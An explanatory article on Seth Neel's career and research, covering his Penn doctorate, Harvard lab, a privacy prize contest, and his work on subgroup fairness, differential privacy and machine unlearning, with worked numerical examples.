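# Seth Neel: career and research from Penn to Harvard Business School and Google Research

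## Education, appointments and the Harvard lab

Seth Neel is a computer scientist who works on privacy and fairness in machine learning. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2020, became an assistant professor at Harvard Business School in 2021, and had joined Google Research by 2025.

Much of his work concerns the people whose data goes into machine learning systems. He has written on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of an algorithm, and on machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to resemble one trained without certain data, using less computation than retraining. He has also studied subgroup fairness, which requires a fairness measure to hold across a very large class of overlapping groups; attacks that expose training data; and data attribution, which estimates how a model's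 predictions would change if it were trained without particular examples.

On his website in mid-2024, Neel listed some research he was proud of, including early papers on unlearning and on fairness in "bandit" problems, where an algorithm learns by trying options and sees only the results of those it tries. He also listed his work on adaptive data analysis, the study of how far an analyst can trust statistics from a dataset when choosing each new question based on earlier answers.

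### Education and Welligence

Neel finished a mathematics degree at Harvard in 2015 and went on to Penn. He held a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship there from 2017 to 2020, according to the awards list in Harvard Business School's *Technology & Operations Management*. His 2020 dissertation was *Towards Ethical Machine Learning: New Algorithms for Fairness and Privacy*.

Penn granted the degree through its graduate group in Statistics, although the thesis, *Towards Ethical Machine Learning*, reads as computer science and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Seth Neel* entry classifies it that way. The same entry lists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, both computer scientists at Penn, as his advisers, but Penn's catalogue record for the thesis lists only Roth.

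Kearns is known for his work in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data and how much data it needs. Roth is a leading theorist of differential privacy and co-wrote a standard textbook on it. Together they wrote *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers on building social norms such as privacy and fairness into algorithms. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council that year, also titled *The Ethical Algorithm*, Kearns said that earlier books had described the harms of machine learning well but had mostly ended with calls for better laws, regulations and watchdogs. He agreed with those calls but said engineers could also improve the algorithms themselves. Neel's thesis is part of this work on designing better algorithms.

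During his doctorate, Neel also co-founded Welligence, a Houston company that sells data and analysis on oil and gas production. The *Welligence* page in the business directory Employbl lists Neel and Ross Lubetkin as founders, Lubetkin as chief executive, and $41 million in funding. The founding year is uncertain, since Employbl gives 2018 and the *Welligence Energy Analytics* page in another directory, Seedtable, gives 2016.

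Forbes put Neel on its 2019 "30 Under 30" list in the energy category. According to its profile, reprinted in Philadelphia Magazine's *Meet the Philadelphians on Forbes 30 Under 30 List for 2019*, his team applied AI to public data on Latin American oilfields to forecast production. Early clients included private equity firms and "supermajors", the largest international oil companies. The company more plausibly started in 2016 than in 2018, since it had clients of that size by the time of the 2019 list, but the profile is not conclusive evidence. Forbes also credited Neel with a doctorate, which Penn did not grant until 2020.

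### Harvard Business School and the two lab names

Neel is an assistant professor of business administration in Harvard Business School's Technology and Operations Management unit, according to the Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Seth Neel* profile. The unit is a slightly surprising place for a privacy theorist because it originally focused on manufacturing and the development of physical products, and later added information technology, supply chains and service industries. In March 2025, the overview in Harvard Business School's *Technology & Operations Management* led with a teaching case about whether a Norwegian shipping company should make its next vessel fully electric. Neel was also affiliated with computer science at Harvard's engineering school, which gave him access to doctoral students in that field.

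His research group goes by two names. Neel calls it the SAFR AI Lab, and in 2024 he called himself its principal investigator, the academic who leads a research group and is responsible for its work. The lab's stated mission is to build tools that make AI systems fairer, more transparent, more private and safer. It wants theory to guide its methods and experiments, but its stated aim is to release tools that can affect practice in the near term.

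Harvard uses a different name for the lab. *Revolutionizing Data Privacy*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article for business readers about one of Neel's unlearning papers, identifies him as principal investigator at the Trustworthy AI Lab. The lab is part of the institute, formerly called the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

Neither Neel nor Harvard equates the Trustworthy AI Lab with SAFR in these descriptions. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's page *Dan Ley* lists Ley, a doctoral student, as a member of the Trustworthy AI Lab. Ley's papers are with another Harvard professor, Himabindu Lakkaraju, and Neel is not an author of the ones on Lakkaraju's publication list. The Trustworthy AI Lab is therefore probably a wider grouping within the institute, and SAFR is probably Neel's own team, though this inference from membership is fairly weak.

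It is also unclear who else leads the Trustworthy AI Lab. The only group Lakkaraju says she leads on her website is a separate one, AI4LIFE, though she would be the obvious candidate because she works in the same unit on the same range of problems and the institute helps fund her research. Neel and Harvard both call him a "principal investigator", and neither calls him the founder of either lab.

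### Collaborators

Until 2021 Neel's regular co-author was Roth, usually along with other researchers connected to Penn, according to the list of his conference papers in ML Anthology's *Neel, Seth*. From 2023 his co-authors are mostly from Harvard.

Lakkaraju is an assistant professor with appointments in the business school and the computer science department. She has a doctorate from Stanford and works mainly on interpretability, which aims to explain why a model produced a given output. She and Neel have written two conference papers together, one in 2023 on the privacy risks of algorithmic recourse (advice to people rejected by an algorithm on what to change to get a different result) and one in 2024 on unlearning in language models.

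Martin Pawelczyk was first author on both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard working on trustworthy AI. He has also published with Lakkaraju without Neel.

Neel and Salil Vadhan jointly advise Roy Rinberg, a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard. Before Harvard, Rinberg worked in software at Ouster, which makes lidar sensors, and wrote a master's thesis at Columbia, according to OpenDP's *Roy Rinberg*. Vadhan is a theoretical computer scientist who works on cryptography, computational complexity and data privacy. He is a faculty director of OpenDP, an open-source software project for differential privacy, according to the data.org profile *Salil Vadhan, Ph.D*. Neel's six co-authors on *Attribute-to-Delete*, a 2024 unlearning paper, included Rinberg and researchers from MIT and Stanford.

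In August 2025, Ari Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel published *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, a paper about checking data attributions. It lists Karchmer's affiliations as Morgan Stanley's machine learning research group and Harvard Business School.

### The privacy prize challenge

Harvard Business School lists Neel as a winner of the first phase of a US government privacy competition in 2022. His team took second place in the contest's pandemic forecasting track in 2023.

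The American and British governments ran the competition in parallel to encourage privacy-enhancing technologies. Entrants had to use federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their raw data. They could work on detecting financial crime or on forecasting a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. Neel was on a six-person team called MusCAT, with Hyunghoon Cho, David Froelicher, Denis Loginov, David Wu and Yun William Yu. Their institutions included the Broad Institute, MIT, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Toronto.

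The first phase required only a concept paper. The American contest drew 59 qualified submissions from 56 teams, and MusCAT won first place and $30,000, according to Chung's *Meet the Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge*. The US standards agency NIST announced the result on 10 November 2022 in *Winners Announced in First Phase of UK-US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*.

MusCAT was designed to split the prediction problem by scale. A person's risk depends on their individual contacts, the places they share with others and how widely the disease has spread in the population. The team proposed to learn each component separately, using whatever mix of privacy techniques gave the best trade-off between privacy and accuracy at that scale.

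Teams then had until January 2023 to turn their papers into working code. The pandemic data simulated nine weeks of daily contacts among more than 7 million people in Virginia. After a first round of judging, independent "red teams" attacked the remaining prototypes to test their privacy claims. MusCAT finished second in the pandemic track and won $50,000, according to Qi in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* and the official list in NSF's *At Summit for Democracy, the United States and the United Kingdom Announce Winners*. First place went to a Carnegie Mellon team that included Steven Wu, who had written papers with Neel and Roth at Penn.

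Only four teams submitted complete systems in the pandemic track. Three reached the final round, and all three won prizes. Members of the ETH Zurich red team, which won its own part of the contest, told Qi that the pandemic systems "had little utility" and did no better than more private models that each organisation could train alone. They were criticising the track as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much of the criticism applies to MusCAT. The MusCAT team did not specify in its contest profiles who had built what. Neel's listed expertise was the theory of private machine learning, while his teammates covered cryptography, biomedical computing and security engineering.

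### Google Research

According to a notice from the SAFR AI Lab, as of 2025 Neel has joined Google Research and the lab is not accepting new students. In his August 2025 paper with Karchmer and Pawelczyk, he gave his affiliation as "Google Research and Harvard Business School".

An online aggregator describes him as on leave from Harvard. Leave would explain the double affiliation, but so would a joint or part-time appointment, and neither the lab nor the August paper mentions leave. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls him an assistant professor in the present tense, but in an undated article about a 2024 paper, so it doesn't establish his status after the move. The latest dated evidence, from August 2025, indicates that he worked at Google Research and kept some tie to Harvard. It doesn't show what that tie was or whether it changed in 2026.

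### Models, training data, loss and retraining

Understanding Neel's research requires a few basic terms. A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A hospital might want a model that takes a patient's record and outputs the probability that the patient will return within a month. The *training data* is the set of examples the model learns from, in this case old records and what happened to each patient.

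The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. One simple choice is the square of the gap between the prediction and the truth. If the model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of returning and the patient does return (which counts as 1), the loss is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the patient stays away (which counts as 0), the loss is 0.9² = 0.81. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training data small:

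$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)$$

Here θ is the set of all parameters, z₁ to zₙ are the n training examples, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The computer usually starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps, each of which slightly lowers the loss on some examples.

Each record therefore affects parameters that all the other records have shaped too. An engineer can delete a patient's row from a database, but the model has no matching row to delete. The straightforward remedy is *retraining*, which means discarding the parameters, removing the record from the training data and running the whole training process again. Because training involves chance, two runs on identical data generally end with somewhat different parameters, so a retrained model is one draw from a range of possible models.

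Retraining is simple but can take a great deal of computation. Karchmer and colleagues cite a data attribution project that trained three million small neural networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, to work out how the examples affected predictions. They add that *Attribute-to-Delete* needed more than 10,000 trained models for unlearning, which they call a less stringent task. *Fine-tuning*, which takes less computation, keeps the trained model and makes small adjustments to its parameters. Many unlearning methods work this way, and their designers have to show that the adjusted model behaves as a retrained one would.

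## Doctoral research at Penn: fairness for subgroups and differential privacy

As a doctoral student, Neel worked with Kearns, Roth and Steven Wu on a loophole in common tests of algorithmic fairness. These tests compare a statistic across a few groups, such as men, women and the members of each race. The statistic might be the share of each group accepted by a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "accept" and "reject". Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) showed in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that a classifier can pass all of these comparisons and still treat combinations of the groups very differently. The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2018.

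### The blue and green example

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues illustrated the problem using people who are either blue or green and either male or female. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and a classifier accepts every blue man, every green woman and nobody else. It accepts half of men, half of women, half of blue people and half of green people, so a check on colour alone or sex alone finds no disparity. Yet it accepts all blue men and no blue women. The researchers called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

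Their remedy was subgroup fairness. A classifier meets this standard if every group g in a chosen class satisfies

$$\Pr[g]\cdot\bigl|\Pr[\text{accept}\mid g]-\Pr[\text{accept}]\bigr|\le\gamma$$

A group's unfairness is its share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The most unfairness allowed is γ. Blue men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 0.5 above the overall rate, so their unfairness is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Men as a whole are half the population and are accepted at the overall rate, so their unfairness is 0.5 × 0 = 0. A limit of γ = 0.01 would rule out this classifier if the class of groups included combinations of colour and sex.

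The formula includes group size because nobody can reliably estimate an acceptance rate from a handful of records. This weakens protection for small groups. At γ = 0.005, the acceptance rate of a group with 10% of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 5 percentage points, while that of a group with 1% can differ by up to 50. Combining attributes tends to produce small groups, so the weaker protection affects the people the definition is meant to help.

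The class also cannot contain every possible group. Any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it gets wrong, so counting that set would rule out every classifier that makes mistakes. Kearns and colleagues therefore required a class with limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of people its groups can divide in every possible way. They considered groups defined by combining attributes, such as "black and female", and groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff. With such classes, unfairness measured on a large enough dataset is close to the true unfairness in the population.

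### Why auditing is hard

Thirty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion combinations to check. The amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but checking the groups one at a time takes far too long, so an auditor needs a faster way to find the worst group.

Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a classifier for unfairness to subgroups is essentially the same problem as agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, a program must find a rule in a given class that predicts labels better than chance. At least one rule in the class does so, but there may be no perfect rule. The auditor turns auditing into a learning problem by treating the classifier's decisions as the labels and trying to predict them from the protected attributes alone.

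In the blue and green example, the rule "accepted if a blue man" predicts the decision correctly for everyone except green women. It is right 75% of the time, while a guess from colour alone or sex alone is right 50% of the time. More generally, if a classifier accepts half the population, a group with unfairness γ yields a rule that is right with probability at least ½ + γ. Conversely, a rule that is right with probability ½ + γ yields a group with unfairness at least γ/2.

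A fast auditor that always worked would therefore also be a fast agnostic learner. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such learner exists, even for simple classes like combinations of attributes. But this result concerns the worst case, and engineers routinely use methods such as logistic regression on learning problems with this kind of hardness. Because the equivalence holds for each dataset, a method that solves the learning problem on a given dataset can also audit a classifier on it.

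### The learner-auditor game

Auditing only detects unfairness. To train a fair classifier, the researchers set up a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, between a Learner that chooses a classifier and an Auditor that chooses a group. The Learner tries to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness to the Auditor's group, and the Auditor tries to maximise the total.

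The version they tested goes in rounds:

1. The Learner picks the classifier with the lowest error plus penalties, given the groups the Auditor has chosen so far.
2. The Auditor looks at the average behaviour of all the Learner's classifiers so far and picks the group with the largest violation. If no violation exceeds γ, it imposes no penalty.
3. After the last round, the output is a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers.

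At equilibrium neither player can do better by changing strategy, so the mixture has the lowest error of any that meets the fairness limit. The researchers proved that a more complicated, randomised version gets close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds. The simpler version has a proof of convergence only in the limit, but it needs much less computation per round.

Both proofs assume perfect subroutines, or "oracles", for the learning problems that each player must solve. No such subroutine exists for the worst case, so the researchers used linear regression instead. The guarantees then no longer strictly applied, so the researchers needed experiments to find out whether the method worked.

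### What the experiments found

The first test used data on 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime, with protected groups defined by 18 mostly race-related attributes. Kearns and colleagues measured unfairness in false positive rates, here the share of lower-crime communities that the classifier wrongly labelled high-crime. Always predicting "lower crime" gives an error rate of about 0.30. Their algorithm produced a range of classifiers, from one with an error of about 0.21 and no detected unfairness to one with an error of 0.12 and unfairness of 0.025.

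The follow-up study added three datasets, two of which the researchers had cut down from much larger ones to balance the outcomes.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Prediction | Error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | High violent crime | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Passing the bar exam | 0.49 |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Course performance | 0.47 |
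| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Income of $50,000 or more | 0.50 |

On the crime data, Kearns and colleagues cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005, while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that means cutting a 26-percentage-point gap in the false positive rate to less than 5 points. On the student data, they removed all the unfairness the Auditor could detect, with a 2% increase in error.

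They also tested whether gerrymandering happens by accident or whether fairness on single attributes is enough in practice. For comparison, they ran an algorithm by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that equalises false positive rates only across groups defined by one attribute. On three of the four datasets, it left much more subgroup unfairness than their own method did. The exception was Law School, where enforcing fairness on single attributes was almost enough to achieve subgroup fairness too. Having few protected attributes doesn't explain this, since Adult has even fewer and showed a large gap.

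Without perfect subroutines, the algorithm still had not converged on the Adult dataset after about 180,000 rounds, although it produced useful classifiers along the way. The Auditor's regression can also miss the worst group, which is harder to notice and makes the classifier look fairer than it is.

The researchers checked for this on the crime data by limiting the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and testing 400 groups by brute force. At the start, 61% of the groups had unfairness above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, none was above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the Auditor wasn't missing much with two attributes. It is weaker evidence for 18 attributes, where brute force is impractical and a miss is more likely.

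All of these results are also in-sample, meaning the researchers measured error and fairness on the same records they trained on. They acknowledged this and pointed to the theory, under which results should be similar on new data if the dataset is large enough. That condition may well not hold with 396 students and thousands of possible groups, and they listed tests on new data as future work.

Someone must also choose the class of groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover any group outside it. The researchers noted that other attributes in the crime data, such as gender, arguably deserved protection too. They argued for keeping the class simple enough that people can understand what the groups represent, and left the choice between accuracy and fairness to policymakers and the people affected. I think this is reasonable, but the old problem of naming groups in advance remains in another form,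 because someone must now name the attributes and the ways of combining them.

### Adoption and related work

IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), includes the method. Its documentation describes a "GerryFairClassifier" and cites both papers. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced the toolkit, lists moving fairness algorithms from research into industry as one of the toolkit's aims.

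The latest AIF360 documentation still includes the method. By default, it runs for at most 10 rounds, but the researchers needed thousands on the Law School data, so a user who keeps the default may get much less fairness than the papers report. Inclusion in the toolkit also isn't evidence that companies use the method. The researchers released their own code as GerryFair, with Neel among the maintainers, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it.

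The 2018 follow-up study compared the new method with only one fairness algorithm, on four datasets. Later writers sometimes overstate these experiments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, says the study found subgroup violations in several common kinds of fairness algorithm, including reweighting and adversarial debiasing.

Neel had earlier worked on a stricter idea, fairness to individuals. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studied bandit algorithms that choose among applicants. It required that, at every step of learning, a less qualified applicant never have a better chance of being chosen than a more qualified one. The algorithm meets this requirement by giving two applicants equal chances until there is strong evidence of which is better. This approach assumes an accurate link between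 an applicant's features and true quality, and it doesn't correct biased data or past injustice. Subgroup fairness gives individuals a weaker guarantee but doesn't need that assumption. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) cites the bandit paper under its published title, *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*.

### Differential privacy

The other half of Neel's doctoral work concerned differential privacy. An algorithm A is (ε,δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

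$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most about 11.05%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. With δ = 0.001, the maximum would be about 11.15%.

Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the share of its 1,000 patients who returned within a month. Changing one record moves the share by at most 0.001. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise whose average size is this maximum change divided by ε. At ε = 0.1, the average size is 0.01, or one percentage point.

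Two properties make the definition convenient. Any further calculation on a private output is just as private, as long as it doesn't use the data again. If an analyst releases several private outputs, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of their ε values.

### Accuracy First

In most differential privacy theory, an analyst chooses the privacy parameter ε and then gets the best accuracy possible. *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017) starts with a company that needs a certain accuracy and wants as much privacy as that allows.

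The analyst could look up a theorem that relates ε to accuracy and solve for ε. Such theorems cover the worst case, so the resulting ε is usually much larger, and the privacy much weaker, than the data requires. Trying several values of ε is more precise, but each attempt reveals something about the data. If an analyst trains separate models at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and stops at the last, the training alone adds up to a privacy loss of ε = 1.5.

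The researchers avoided most of this privacy loss by starting with a very noisy model and gradually removing noise. Their algorithm uses a technique from Fragkiskos Koufogiannis and colleagues that links the noise at each level to the noise at the next. The noisier models then reveal nothing beyond what the least noisy one does, so the total privacy loss for the same four models is 0.8. A separate private test checks whether each model is accurate enough, and its privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels.

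The final ε depends on when the search stops, which depends on the data, so nobody can guarantee a value in advance. The researchers defined "ex-post privacy", a weaker guarantee than ordinary differential privacy, to measure the loss once the output is known. If no level passes the test, the algorithm releases the model without noise, and the privacy loss has no limit.

They tested the method by predicting the popularity of 100,000 Twitter posts, and compared it with a search that doubles ε after each failure. For an accuracy target of 0.05 (the extra loss allowed over the best model), their method had a privacy risk factor, e^ε, of about 10, compared with 495 for doubling. For a looser target of 0.075, the factors were 4.65 and 56.6. A factor of 10 is still weak privacy, since one person's record could make some outputs ten times as likely. *Towards Practical Differential Privacy in Data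 Analysis* (2022) addressed the same question with a theoretical analysis of how ε affects a model's accuracy.

### Privacy as a cure for statistical bias

Differential privacy is also useful when nobody's privacy is at stake. For example, a website might test several advertisements and show the more successful ones more often. An advertisement that does badly at first by chance is then shown less often, so its low average is seldom corrected, while one that does well by chance is shown more often, which corrects its high average. The recorded averages therefore tend to be too low.

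Neel and Roth (2018), in *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy*, proved that this bias is small if the algorithm chooses its options in a differentially private way. Privacy stops any single result from having much influence on later choices, and that influence is what causes the bias. For an option with true average μ, after T rounds, the bias is at most

$$(e^{\varepsilon}-1+T\delta)\,\mu$$

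At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, this is about 5% of the true average.

In a simulation with 20 options and 500 rounds, the average bias was 0.0698 for a standard algorithm and 0.00176 for a private one at ε = 0.05. This comparison somewhat overstates the private algorithm's advantage. With so much noise and so few rounds, it probably had little chance to learn which options were best, and an algorithm that chooses almost at random has little bias anyway. Neel and Roth acknowledged that the privacy levels their theory recommends give good rewards only over long runs. In a longer simulation they set ε to 400, which is too high to guarantee anything, and found that the private algorithm earned rewards comparable to the standard one's with about a seventh of the bias. Their theory doesn't explain this result, which suggests that the method works better than their proofs can show.

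To simulate the consequences for scientific conclusions, they also ran a standard algorithm for choosing among options and then tested for an effect they knew did not exist. A valid test at the usual 5% threshold would give a false positive 5% of the time, but theirs did so 76% of the time. Their theory supplies a correction for data gathered by a private algorithm, but this simulation did not test it.

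### The connection to learning theory

A central question in learning theory is when a pattern in a sample also holds in the population it came from. The usual guarantees apply only when the analyst chose the questions before seeing the data. In adaptive data analysis, analysts choose questions based on earlier answers, so they risk mistaking quirks of the sample for real patterns. They could use fresh data for each question, but 100 questions would then need 100 times as much data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that differential privacy can reduce this requirement. It limits how much the answers depend on any one record, so they can't reveal much about the sample's quirks, and answers that are private and accurate on the sample are also accurate for the population. The data required then grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 questions need about 10 times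 as much data, ignoring constant factors.

Those constants were so large that the method beat fresh data only on enormous datasets, so it had little effect on practice. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019), which Neel co-wrote, gave a simpler proof with much better constants. Neel and his coauthors imagined drawing a new dataset after the analyst has received all the answers, from among the datasets that could have produced them. The answers must fit this new dataset as well as they fit the original, so they must be close to the average over all such datasets. Privacy ensures that this average is close to the true value for the population. With the new bounds, the method beats fresh data at far smaller dataset sizes than before. The square-root growth is the same, and earlier work had shown that it can't be improved in the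 worst case.

### Private optimisation without convexity

Neel also worked on training private models when the loss is not convex, meaning it may have many separate low points. One standard method adds a random term to the loss and finds the exact minimum, but earlier proofs that it protects privacy required the loss to be convex. Neel, Roth and colleagues removed that requirement in *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (2019). On the Adult dataset, their method substantially outperformed private logistic regression.

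Like the fairness work, the method relies on a solver with no worst-case guarantee of speed or success. Here, though, a solver that misses the minimum could break the privacy guarantee. Neel, Roth and Wu gave a fix in an earlier paper for solvers that can certify when they have found the true minimum, such as the integer programming software in the Adult experiment.

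## Deleting data from a trained model: definitions, methods and data attribution

In 2020 Neel began publishing on alternatives to retraining that require less computation. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) defined what an alternative must achieve and gave a method that provably does so for simple models.

### What counts as deletion

Because retraining involves chance, the definition compares probabilities. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a retrained model. The unlearning method meets the (ε,δ) standard if, for every set S of possible models,

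$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta$$

The formula is the same as in differential privacy, but here it compares an updated model with a retrained one. Antonio Ginart and colleagues proposed the idea for a single deletion, and Neel and colleagues extended it to long sequences of deletions and additions.

Their basic method has four steps:

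1. Train the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, until it is close to the lowest point.
2. When a deletion request arrives, remove the record and start from the current parameters instead of random ones.
3. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on the remaining data.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter and publish the result. Keep the version without noise secret, as the starting point for the next request.

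The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and curves upward at a rate of at least m. Deleting one of n records then moves the lowest point by at most 2L/(mn), where L is the fastest rate at which the loss on one example can change. If L = 1, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the lowest point moves by at most 0.002. Each gradient step shrinks the distance to the new lowest point by a constant factor. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at most 1, that factor is about 0.82, and ten steps remove about 87% of the distance. The updated model therefore ends up very close to the retrained model, and adding a little noise hides the difference. The steps also shrink any error left from previous deletions, so it doesn't build up over a long series of requests.

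None of this holds for a neural network, whose loss can have many low points. Retraining might end at one far from the current model, and adding enough noise to hide that distance would ruin the model. For convex losses with a flat bottom, the researchers added a penalty on large parameters to create curvature. A stronger penalty reduces the noise needed but pulls the model further from the best fit to the data.

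Retraining to the same accuracy takes more gradient steps than this method, but the number of extra steps grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The saving in computation is therefore limited, and the method helps most when a few steps per deletion give enough accuracy.

The noise also helps protect privacy. Someone who sees a model before and after a deletion may be able to work out whose data was removed, even if the deletion was perfect. The published models in *Descent-to-Delete* are differentially private, which limits what an observer can learn by comparing them, provided that the noiseless parameters stay secret.

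### Requests that depend on the published model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them, and such requests are called "adaptive". For example, if security researchers publish an attack that exposes certain people in the training data, those people are more likely to request deletion. By contrast, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects all its requests before it publishes a model's parameters, so nobody can base a request on the final model.

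The basic method in *Descent-to-Delete* handles adaptive requests because it draws fresh noise after each one. Many other methods rely on random choices made during training, and their proofs assume that requests are independent of those choices. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), which Neel co-wrote, showed that the deletion guarantees of such methods can fail when requests are adaptive.

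Their main example was SISA, a method by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues that works with any kind of model. It randomly splits the data into "shards", trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on each prediction. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contains it. If deletion requests don't depend on the split, the result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining would produce.

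Suppose a dataset contains two copies of every example, and SISA splits it into three shards. Each model correctly classifies only the examples in its own shard, so the majority vote is right only when the two copies land in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. An adversary then deletes every example that the vote gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are in the same shard, so the vote gets them all wrong. Full retraining would split the remaining data again and get about two-thirds right, so its results are easy to distinguish from SISA's after the deletions.

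Gupta and colleagues fixed this by applying differential privacy to the random choices made in training instead of to people's records. The company adds noise to the vote so that no single model has much influence on a published prediction. The predictions, and any requests based on them, then reveal little about the split. The researchers proved that if a method publishes its results this way, a guarantee for independent requests extends to adaptive requests, with slightly weaker parameters.

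Each prediction uses some of the privacy budget, and the company must retrain everything when the budget runs out. By the paper's formula, a total budget of ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ lasts for about 2,260 predictions if each one uses 0.001. At that rate, the noise would also overwhelm the vote unless the company had thousands of models. The researchers acknowledged that their theorems would not give useful parameters in most realistic settings.

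They also tested whether weaker privacy helps in practice, using three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) split into two or six shards. The attacker could see each shard's model. Neural networks tend to be overconfident on examples they trained on, so the attacker guessed that each example belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. The attacker then deleted the examples that seemed to belong to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' models had become less accurate than the others. By symmetry, this would happen half the time after full retraining, but under SISA the rate was clearly different.

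Adding modest noise during training made the rate statistically consistent with one half again and reduced accuracy only slightly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and a better attack might still succeed at the same noise level.

Other researchers have questioned whether retraining is the right standard. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) calls it "fundamentally flawed" as a guarantee of privacy when requests are adaptive. Suppose other users delete their data in a pattern that depends on Alice's record. After Alice leaves, the list of remaining users still carries information about her, and even a perfectly retrained model can reveal it. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines the privacy problems of perfect retraining and discusses stricter definitions that would give all the deleted users differential privacy as a group. These objections matter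 if the purpose of deletion is privacy, but less so if it is to remove the effect of outdated or mislabelled data.

### Missing targets in deep networks

For deep networks, most unlearning methods fine-tune the model without a proof that this removes the influence of the deleted data. Fine-tuning only on the remaining data does little, because the model already fits that data well, so its predictions on the forget set (the data to be deleted) barely change. Many methods therefore also use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set.

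It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. Suppose the forget set contains a photograph of a dog, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "dog". The original model has a loss of 0.1, or a probability of about 90%. A model retrained without this photograph, but with many other photographs of dogs, might have a loss of 0.7, or about 50%. Gradient ascent can push the loss past 0.7 to 3, or about 5%. The model is then much worse on this photograph than a model that was never trained on it, which is a clue that someone asked for the photograph to be deleted.

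Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the "missing targets" problem. The right loss differs for each example, and nobody knows it without retraining. For some examples the loss should not rise at all, because the remaining data contains near-duplicates. When the researchers ran SCRUB, the strongest earlier method, many examples in the forget set came close to their targets and then moved away as it continued.

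In *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* (ICLR 2025), Neel and his co-authors first supposed they had the predictions of a retrained model, the "oracle", for a sample of examples. They could then fine-tune the original model to match those predictions on both the forget set and some of the remaining data. Each example would have its own target, so running the algorithm for longer would no longer cause overshooting.

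Of course, anyone who has the oracle has already retrained the model. The researchers therefore used data attribution to estimate its predictions. They trained thousands of models on random halves of the data and recorded each model's output on a given example. A linear regression then estimated how much each training example adds to that output. To predict the retrained model's output, they started with the current output and subtracted the contributions of the forget set:

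$$\text{target}(x)=\text{current output}(x)-\sum_{i\in\text{forget set}}\beta_i(x)$$

Here βᵢ(x) is the estimated contribution of training example i to the output on x. In the dog example, suppose the output is the log-odds of "dog" and equals 2.25, a probability of about 90%. If the photograph itself contributes 1.6 and two similar photographs in the forget set contribute 0.4 and 0.25, subtracting all three contributions gives a target of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50% and a loss of about 0.7.

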